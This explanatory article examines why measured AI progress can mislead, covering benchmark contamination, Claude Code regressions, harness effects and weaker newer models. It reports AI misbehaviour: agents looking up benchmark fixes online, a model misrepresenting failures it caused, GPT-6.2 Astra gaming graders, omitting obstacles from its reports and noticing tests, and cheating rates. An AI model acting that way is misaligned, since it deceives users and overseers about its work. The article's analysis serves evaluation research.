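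Time limits can have a similar effect, because an agent that runs out of time fails a task it might have solved. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit, which frontier models now rarely reach. The new version also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that every current model solved in all five attempts. Removing such saturated tasks keeps a benchmark useful but lowers the scores of models that had been solving them, so progress across versions looks smaller than it was.

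### Answers the models could find

Terminal-Bench removed two other tasks because their solutions had become public. A benchmark is contaminated when the model has seen its questions or answers during training, so a high score may reflect memorization. Contamination can create a false step change in scores, because a model trained after the answers spread online will do better than one trained before.

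The usual defence against contamination is to keep the tasks secret. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of private tests in its index from 20 percent to 45 percent during the September revisions. Another defence is to use material newer than the model's training data. OpenAI did this for a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, because it worried that models had already encountered the older flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent on the original test. On flaws from the previous three months it scored 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent with looser limits on the length of a run. Astra's score fell from 100 percent to 39 percent. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Astra still led on the newer flaws, which makes its lead more credible than its perfect score.

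Agents can also look up answers during the test. SWE-bench tasks come from real projects whose developers have already fixed the bug. CAIS found agents searching a project's version history for the fix or trying to download the corrected code from the internet. It hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses, but warned that more powerful models may find other workarounds. Even with these restrictions, Opus 4.6 scored higher in CAIS's runs than Anthropic had reported, which suggests that the shortcuts had not inflated Anthropic's figure by much, though the harnesses differed.

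A subtler exploit is to please the grader. The blogger Zvi argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will value, even if the user wanted something else. User feedback on the model was mostly negative, despite strong benchmark scores. This is one commentator's reading of early reactions. At launch, OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

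Some tests are simply faulty. Epoch AI's October newsletter announced verdicts on four benchmarks, and three of them were "Flawed".

### Benchmarks beside real work

People can avoid some of these problems by grading the work themselves. Epoch AI tried this with its own jobs, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores each model by the percentage of requirements it met, using the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch AI could hand over the task. In October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent over 11 tasks.

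Even at a score of 65, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. The agents did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

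In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two newest, and none met its standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. If the two rounds of testing are comparable, Fable 5.2 looks like a step up from Fable 5.1, while GPT-6.2 Astra shows no gain over GPT-6 Astra. The tasks were few and came from a single employer, so one or two unusual results could account for much of the 17-point gap.

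Automated test results partly favor Fable 5.2. It scored 69.9 percent on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3 percent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But GPT-6 Astra had already scored 65.5 percent, so the best available score rose by only 4.4 points, compared with 13.6 points for Anthropic's models. Zvi notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index at its maximum effort setting and ties with its rivals at 62 one setting lower.

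Counting only finished jobs would show no change between February and November, even though the quality of the work changed. When an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his work in February, the AI failed every task, and no model met the full standard on any task in October or November either. But Epoch AI had also dropped a simple charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Because of this threshold effect, an employer can get no use from the models for months and then be able to hand over a task.

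CAIS's Remote Labor Index uses a similar standard on freelance projects, including design, video, data analysis and web apps. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and Fable 5 on 15.8 percent. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 looks like a step between two of Anthropic's tiers. But CAIS also gave the newer models a stronger harness, so the rise since the benchmark's release reflects both better models and a better harness.

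#### OpenAI's record of its own researchers' tasks

The longest series on real work comes from OpenAI, which estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. From August to October, they succeeded on 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis tasks and 43 percent of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour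 research tasks*. Agents that score above 70 percent on DeepSWE may therefore fail most of the software work in a real company.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring and writing that kind of code, agents would succeed 52 percent of the time at the October rates. If researchers shifted to 70 percent monitoring, success would rise to 63 percent with no change in the agents. Success can also fall with no change in the agents, since people who come to trust an agent tend to give it harder jobs.

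Results from only two dates can't show whether improvement between them was gradual or sudden, but data from an earlier period suggest gradual improvement. OpenAI's measured success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still needed at least one human intervention.

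METR's formula gives a rough estimate of the slope. If typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the success rates imply a 50 percent time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The March figure is extrapolated, since it is shorter than any task in the data. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the 131-day doubling time METR estimated from its own tests.

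## When the product changes and the model does not

Most programmers use a model through a product such as Claude Code, whose maker changes the settings and software around the model far more often than it releases a new model. In March and April 2026, many people complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes it had made. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. A product change can also make a model seem suddenly better.

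### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates. Developers who called the models through Anthropic's API saw no effect.

| Change | In force | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A less intelligent agent |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
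| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box and later added reminders that they could change the setting back, but most people stayed on medium. It now calls the change the wrong trade-off.

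A slight drop in test scores can mean a large drop in success on long jobs, because errors at each step compound. Nobody has published how much reliability fell in this case, but compounding could explain why Anthropic measured a small decline while people with long jobs found the tool unusable.

The caching bug made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. That reasoning normally stays in a session's history, so the model can see later why it made an edit. Recently processed text is discounted because it is cached, but Anthropic clears the cache after a period without activity, so anyone who returned to a session after more than an hour would have to pay for the model to read the whole history again without the discount. To reduce that cost, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept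 only the latest block. As Claude continued working, it had less and less record of the reasons for its actions. The deletions also stopped later requests from matching the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

Some people routinely return to old sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer after closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

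Anthropic introduced the instruction to be brief with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks without finding harm. After users complained, it removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time, ran a wider set of tests, and found that this instruction caused a 3 percent drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anyone who tried Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days was therefore judging the model while this instruction was making it perform worse.

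These changes looked like one broad decline because they affected different users on different dates. A user who had set the effort level by hand and always started fresh sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A user who relied on the defaults and kept old sessions open would have had a less thoughtful agent from 4 March, and a forgetful one too from 26 March. That user would then have had six good days after 10 April before quality dropped again. Users' combined complaints on a forum had no clear starting date or common symptom. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

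### Laurenzo's audit

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, who filed it on GitHub in early April. TechRadar took the title of its article, *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, from her conclusion. Her collaborator, Ben Vanik, published the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude Code stores a log of each session on the user's computer, and Vanik had Claude analyse 6,852 of these logs, which contained 234,760 tool calls made between 30 January and 1 April.

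The logs show an agent that read less and less before it changed anything:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files it had not recently read | Approximate number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6% | 1,200 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24% | 14,400 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 34% | 14,900 |

Vanik also tried to measure how much the model was thinking, but Claude Code had begun to hide the text of its thinking. It hid 1.5 percent of thinking blocks on 5 March and all of them from 12 March. Each block still came with a signature, a string of characters that tends to be longer when the thinking is longer. In 7,146 blocks where Vanik could see both, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. From the signatures, Vanik estimated that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters of thinking in early February to about 720 by late February and about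 600 by mid-March.

The counts of files read are mechanical, so it matters little that Claude wrote the report. The baseline is a bigger weakness. It covers two weeks and about 1,200 edits, less than a tenth as many as either later period, because Vanik's January logs were lost. Within the baseline, reads per edit fell from 21.8 one week to 6.3 the next, before anyone had noticed a problem. It also began six days before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so part of the decline may be a difference between two models. Median block length also doesn't measure total thinking, since a model can think in more, shorter blocks.

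Other figures in the report are weaker evidence. A script that Vanik wrote to catch Claude giving up early or disclaiming responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik wrote it in response to that behaviour. Requests to Claude rose 80-fold from February to March, but the team had also deliberately expanded from 1–3 sessions at a time to 10 or more, across 10 projects, a five- to tenfold increase by the report's estimate. That expansion came too late to explain why the agent was reading less by mid-February.

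### Cherny's reply and Anthropic's account

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team answered on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He said that hiding the thinking changed only the display. According to him, responses were faster because the software no longer had to produce summaries of the thinking, and the change did not limit how much the model thought.

Two changes to the defaults did affect thinking. On 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Claude Code moved to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each turn how long to think instead of working within a fixed budget. The second change, the cut to medium effort, came on 3 March according to Cherny, a day earlier than in Anthropic's later account. He advised people who wanted more thinking to raise the effort level. One user in the discussion had not known about the new default and said they had lost about a day's work because of it.

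That advice didn't help Laurenzo's team. Vanik replied to Cherny that the poor results had lasted for a month with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking off. Later that day Cherny read five transcripts from another user, who had been running at high effort throughout, and found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts such as a version number. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user whose transcripts he had read tried it and reported similarly poor results.

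In its 23 April account, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had got worse, that the lower default was one cause, and that usage limits had drained too fast. It did not confirm the 67 percent fall in thinking or the accusation that it had cut thinking and hidden the evidence, and it did not mention adaptive thinking.

The timing of the three changes leaves much of what the audit found unexplained. The agent was already reading less in mid-February, before any of them. The caching bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the instruction to be brief came after they ended. The lower default effort level should not have affected people who had already chosen maximum effort. Adaptive thinking, the switch to Opus 4.6 or a change in the team's work could explain the remaining findings, but the public evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

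Vanik also suspected that Anthropic was limiting the model's thinking when its servers were busy. The logs don't clearly support this, because after 8 March the estimated thinking was 18 percent shorter outside working hours than during them. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) checked the public theories against Anthropic's account and found that the measurements had held up but several of the explanations hadn't, including its own theory that a deliberate change in how long the cache lasts had drained usage limits.

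### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic knew about the loss from medium effort but misjudged how much users would mind. It missed the other two problems. The caching bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, longer than an automated test would normally wait. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, including a change to how thinking was displayed, which suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Their review tool later caught the bug when run with Opus 4.7 and given the relevant code, but not with Opus 4.6.

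The instruction to be brief passed Anthropic's initial tests because they were too narrow. The 3 percent drop would also be hard to see in a standard benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, so one run before the change and one after would probably not reveal the loss. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, an independent website that benchmarks Claude Code every day still showed normal results around the time of Laurenzo's complaint.

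Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the instructions on each model, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

### Earlier faults

Something similar had happened the previous summer, though in Anthropic's servers and not in Claude Code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that overlapped in August and September:

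- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The share was 0.8 percent at first and reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting made some Claude models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
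- From the same day, a compiler bug sometimes made the software ignore the most probable next token. It affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models.

A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some people kept getting worse responses while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't reported.

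OpenAI also had a fault when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, software called a router chose whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answered each question. Sam Altman said the next day that the router had been down for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much dumber than it was. Many people formed their first impression of the model during those hours.

Repairs can also look like improvements in the model. Anthropic finished fixing its servers in mid-September, about ten weeks before it released Opus 4.5. A programmer who gave up on Claude in late August and came back in December was comparing an old model on a faulty service with a new model on a working one.

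### Better harnesses

Conversely, harness improvements could have made an unchanged model seem much better. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on LessWrong, attributes much of the real-world change between April and December 2025 to Claude Code and Codex, and notes that a major Claude Code update came out alongside Opus 4.5. According to the post, METR's time horizons missed this because METR didn't test models in those harnesses.

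METR had in fact done so in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A researcher gave Opus 4.5 the same tasks in Claude Code and in a very simple loop, then resampled the results many times to see how often each came out ahead. Claude Code won in 50.7 percent of the samples, about what chance would give. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5 percent. METR notes that its agents work with nobody to consult, while people using Claude Code or Codex often check in, so the products may help more in practice. The post's author admitted missing the METR tests and found the result surprising.

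A different benchmark gave the opposite answer, in the month that Karpathy named. CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the Princeton team that runs the benchmark, compares four models in Claude Code and in the team's own harness, CORE-Agent:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
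|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.1. In Claude Code, it scored 36 points higher than it had in CORE-Agent, and correcting some grading errors then raised its score to 95 percent. The improvement appeared only with both the new model and the right harness. The team suggests that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Opus 4.5 was also cheaper to run in Claude Code, at $87 compared with $169 in CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

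*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects other large gaps, including 11 points for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and compares them with the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as meaningful model improvements. Some such gaps come from how well researchers connected a harness to a test. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19 percent with a minimal connection and 73 percent with a full one.

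Liu and Han ran the best controlled comparison. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning with the same harness. No harness was best for every model. On a larger set of easier tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 95.1 percent in Claude Code and 93.1 percent in mini-SWE-agent.

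They found a few real differences, but these depended on the model. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others, apparently because it didn't continue answers that hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. Costs varied more than scores. The difference was under 10 percent for some models but three- to fourfold for another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern, with success rates differing by 0 to 8 points and tokens per solved task by up to 40-fold.

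These studies compare different harnesses, but someone who used Claude Code throughout 2025 would want to know whether newer versions were better than older ones. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing that in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source harness, with the same model on 50 tasks. The success rate didn't improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a gain of several points. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a 12-point difference only about half the time. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that changes to how a harness manages the model's context were among the most likely to make the agent worse, and Anthropic's caching bug was a change of that kind.

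A bad harness can therefore hold a strong model back a great deal, but competent harnesses perform about equally well on short, well-specified repairs, so harness updates alone are unlikely to explain the change that long-time Claude Code users noticed in late 2025. A new model matched to its harness is a better explanation, and it fits the CORE-Bench scores. Nobody has published a test that runs the October and December versions of Claude Code with the same model on the long interactive jobs that programmers described.

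### Higher effort by default

A company can also improve what users get by making the model think more. By late April Anthropic had set the default for Opus 4.7 to "xhigh", one level above high, and restored its other models to high. Someone who switched from Opus 4.6 on the medium default in March to Opus 4.7 on 21 April would also have moved up two effort levels and no longer had the caching bug. They would probably have credited the whole improvement to the new model.

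The gain from effort alone may be modest. Snorkel AI's 196-checkpoint benchmark tests whether agents keep code correct and clean as a project grows. GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 29 checkpoints at medium effort and 32 at xhigh, while the cost per checkpoint rose from $1.33 to $3.87. Its code was also less bloated at xhigh, which a programmer might notice more than the three extra passes. But the two runs used different versions of Codex, so even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of effort from that of the harness.

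### Staged release

Companies decide when the public can use a model, and uneven delays can create a jump that has nothing to do with the pace of research. If Anthropic held back every model for two months, its public models would follow the same curve as its internal ones, two months late. But if it held one model back for longer than usual while releasing weaker ones, the public would see a jump when that model came out.

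This is roughly what happened in 2026. Partners with Mythos Preview would have noticed a large improvement in April, about 6 points over Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's scale, and little more when Fable 5 came out in June. Ordinary customers got only Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in between, so they got most of that gain at once with Fable 5.

Export controls then delayed lasting access to Fable 5 until 1 July, about twelve weeks after the April announcement. At the industry's usual pace, scores rise about 3 points in twelve weeks, so more than half of the 4.8-point jump from Opus 4.8 could be due to the wait. Willison's date for his second turning point, June and July, therefore depends partly on decisions by Anthropic and the US government. The delay mattered less to people willing to use any company's models, because OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 Pro since April, and it scored almost as high as Fable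 5.

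## When a newer model is worse

Developers who called Anthropic's models through its API did not notice the faults in Claude Code that spring. Comparing results from the API and the app is the basic way to tell a worse model from a worse product. A fair test runs the old and new versions through the API, at the same reasoning effort, on the same tasks. If the old version's score is unchanged and the new one's is lower, the model got worse. If both do well through the API and only the app does poorly, the problem is in the app. If the old version's score has dropped, something changed in the company's servers or in the test.

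These conditions are harder to meet than they sound. One model name can cover several versions. Google, for example, released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten weeks in 2025. Calling Fable directly doesn't guarantee that Fable answers, because its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. This affected OpenAI's launch comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine that used a fallback model. OpenAI also ran Astra at xhigh effort and Fable at its maximum.

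A fair test also needs many tasks. Suppose an old and a new version of a model attempt the same 100 tasks. Both pass the same 60 and fail the same 20. Of the other 20, the old version alone passes 13 and the new one alone passes 7, so the score falls from 73 to 67 percent. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that bad for the new one about 13 percent of the time. With 400 tasks in the same proportions, it would do so about 0.5 percent of the time. A programmer who sees a new model fail a few familiar tasks has seen far fewer than 100, and probably hasn't counted the tasks that only the new model gets right.

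### Falls on Epoch AI's index

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, at least eight models released since March 2025 scored lower than the previous model in the same line. None of them was a Claude Opus or Sonnet model.

| Older model | Score (90% interval) | Newer model | Score (90% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | May 2025 version | 143.0 (139.6–145.8) | −1.6 |
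| Gemini 2.5 Flash, May 2025 | 142.3 (140.1–143.5) | June 2025 version | 140.5 (137.6–142.1) | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (fixed) | GPT-5.1 | 149.6 (148.6–150.8) | −0.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 146.8 (140.2–147.9) | MiniMax-M2.7 | 146.0 (138.5–147.9) | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 152.1 (149.3–154.1) | Grok 4.3 Beta | 149.2 (147.8–150.6) | −2.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 (149.4–152.6) | Kimi K2.7 Code | 150.5 (149.0–152.0) | −0.5 |
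| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.4 (147.5–151.4) | Qwen3.7-Plus | 148.3 (146.5–150.5) | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 154.4 (152.8–156.4) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 154.1 (152.7–156.0) | −0.3 |

Every pair of intervals overlaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose again to 145.8 in June 2025, but a constant score of 145 would fall within all three of its intervals, so the apparent fall and recovery could be entirely noise.

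Some declines like these would appear even if every release were a real improvement. If a new version is 2 points better, and the difference between two scores has a typical error of 1.7 points, it will score below its predecessor about one time in eight. Epoch AI's data contain more than 40 such pairs since March 2025, so about five false declines would not be surprising.

Grok 4.3 Beta is the best candidate for a real decline. The two Grok intervals overlap only from 149.3 to 150.6, and overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, two equally good models would produce a gap of 2.9 points or more in that direction about 4 percent of the time. With so many pairs compared, one gap of that size is weak evidence. Grok 4.3 was also a beta, and Grok 4.5 scored 153.9 in July.

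### When more thinking lowers the score

The effort setting can also make a newer model look worse than it is. On Cognition's FrontierCode, Claude Opus 5 scored lower as its reasoning effort rose above medium. Someone who switched from an older model at medium effort to Opus 5 at maximum effort might therefore blame the new model for a loss caused by the setting.

One possible explanation is the benchmark's scoring. A solution gets zero if it fails a single blocking criterion, and an agent that thinks for longer may change more of the project. If the extra thinking leads to ten more edits, each with a 2 percent chance of breaking a blocking criterion, about 18 percent of the solutions that would have passed would score zero, even if most of the edits are improvements. Longer thinking can also lead a model to abandon a correct first answer, or use up the time or context it needs to finish.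 Comparing patch sizes across effort levels would help to separate these explanations, because patches should grow as scores fall if the first one is right.

The pattern isn't universal. GPT-6 Astra passed slightly more of Snorkel AI's checkpoints at xhigh effort than at medium. The best setting can vary with the model and the kind of work, so a comparison at a single setting can favour either model.

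### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

Many users found GPT-6.2 Astra worse to work with than GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's launch results showed gains on almost every test. OpenAI reported that the newer model beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, 9 points on a test of scientific work in a terminal, and 6.2 points on OpenAI's own test of long professional projects, where it also wrote 22 percent fewer output tokens.

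Zvi, who collected reactions over about the first ten days, concluded that Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. In his account, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, often does more than was asked, and aims for what an AI grader would reward. The media company Every, whose 30 staff try new models on their own work, reported that nobody on the team loved it and nobody who tried it switched back. Every called it a real step back for writing and found that it stopped too soon when asked to build a whole program.

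Widening a task and stopping early both come from misjudging how much the user wants done. Stopping early might also be a side effect of the lower token use that OpenAI advertised, though nobody has tested that.

Sam Altman admitted at launch that the models could be nicer to work with, and said OpenAI would give that priority in its next releases. He also argued that the intelligence was worth a little extra effort, and some users agreed. One said that Astra had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Opus 5.5. Another found it very good at proving things that Opus 5.5 could not. Others valued it as a code reviewer. One regular user of the Astra models rated it equal to the leading Claude models in intelligence, worse in judgement and much better at writing clearly, which is hard to reconcile with Every's assessment of its writing.

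Several people who dislike talking to Astra still use it as a subagent, where another model gives it a limited task and checks the result. One told the supervising model to keep Astra "out of the weeds". This arrangement suits a model that is strong on well-defined problems and weak at understanding intentions, and it is better evidence for Zvi's description than the number of complaints.

Much of this testimony doesn't bear on whether Astra got worse, because people were comparing it with Claude. Every, however, was comparing it with earlier models when it remarked on writing. In September its staff writer Katie Parrott reported that the team would try GPT-6 Astra for writing, so in two months Every went from recommending the line for writing to warning against it. But another user thought version 6.2 felt like an improvement on the original. That user had found 6.2 unusable at first because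 it refused ordinary requests, until an update fixed the problem. Two people who tried "GPT-6.2 Astra" in different weeks may therefore have used different products.

OpenAI's system card is stronger evidence, because OpenAI ran the same tests on both versions. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, a coding agent might report that a job is done without mentioning a test it couldn't get to run. OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Zvi adds that scores on some biology tests fell slightly.

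The claim that Astra optimises for graders is less well supported. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on tests by the safety company Gray Swan of how often models cheat to pass a check. Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 4.1 percent for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, ranks the models differently. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Opus 5.5 was the most honest model, with a cheating rate of 11 percent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent.

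Neither test quite addresses the complaint. A model can score well without breaking any rules, for example by adding sections that a scoring guide would reward but the reader would skip. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so a low rate of cheating in tests may understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

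In December, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken "steps back on many forms of usefulness" and that he was still mostly using Opus 5.5. When Epoch AI tested the model on its own work, it did no better than GPT-6 Astra despite its gains on the benchmarks, which fits a milder version of Zvi's view.

### The TASTE rerun

Research judgement is one of the few forms of judgement that people have tested on successive models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only confident judgements, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, and the researchers agree with one another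 on an estimated 77 percent of them.

A model that guesses should get 50 percent on this test. In August 2026, Fable 5 got 60 percent, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models were near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra was below it. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that scores decline over time once the test removes a shortcut, especially among OpenAI's models.

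Any one of these scores means little, because a model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent 19 times out of 20. A decline across many models is stronger evidence, but they all judged the same pairs, so a few unusual pairs could skew all their scores in the same direction.

A score reliably below 50 percent would mean that a model consistently preferred what the researchers rejected, not that it had no judgement. Fable 5's August results hint at this. It chose correctly on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, or about 51 of them. If those are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Guessing would do that badly less than 2 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models put too much weight on how well each one answers it. Researchers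 may care more about whether the work is worth doing.

Zvi suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research, in which case the falling scores reflect disagreement and not a loss of skill. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on TasteVal, another test of research taste, with a score above the trend. But TasteVal may be closer to a test of experimental design, the writer Gwern has criticised it, and some of its answers may have leaked. The two tests don't establish whether Astra's research judgement got better or worse.

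### How training can trade one ability for another

Because reinforcement learning mostly rewards what software can check, there is reason to expect gains on hard problems alongside weaker judgement. In the simplest version, where the model chooses among a few behaviours, the push on each one is:

push on a behaviour = (how often the model does it) × (its reward − the average reward)

When a request could mean two things, an agent can ask which one the user meant or guess. Automated training tasks usually have nobody to answer, so asking earns a reward of 0. Guessing earns 1 whenever it matches the hidden test. Suppose that happens 60 percent of the time, and the model starts out asking and guessing equally often. Its average reward is then 0.3, so training pushes it toward guessing by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15 and away from asking by the same amount. After many rounds, the model nearly always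 guesses.

A real user is better off when the model asks instead of guessing. If 40% of guesses are wrong and each wrong guess wastes half an hour, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average, while answering a question takes one minute. The training has therefore made the model less useful to that user, even though it does better on its training tasks.

Other behaviour doesn't affect the reward at all. If the software checks only the code, an agent gets the same reward whether or not its report mentions a known obstacle. Honest reporting can therefore lag while coding improves. It can also get worse as a side effect of training, because the same network produces the code and the report. Companies use people and other models to grade what software can't check, but a model trained that way may learn to do what the grader likes instead of what the user needs, which is Zvi's complaint about Astra.

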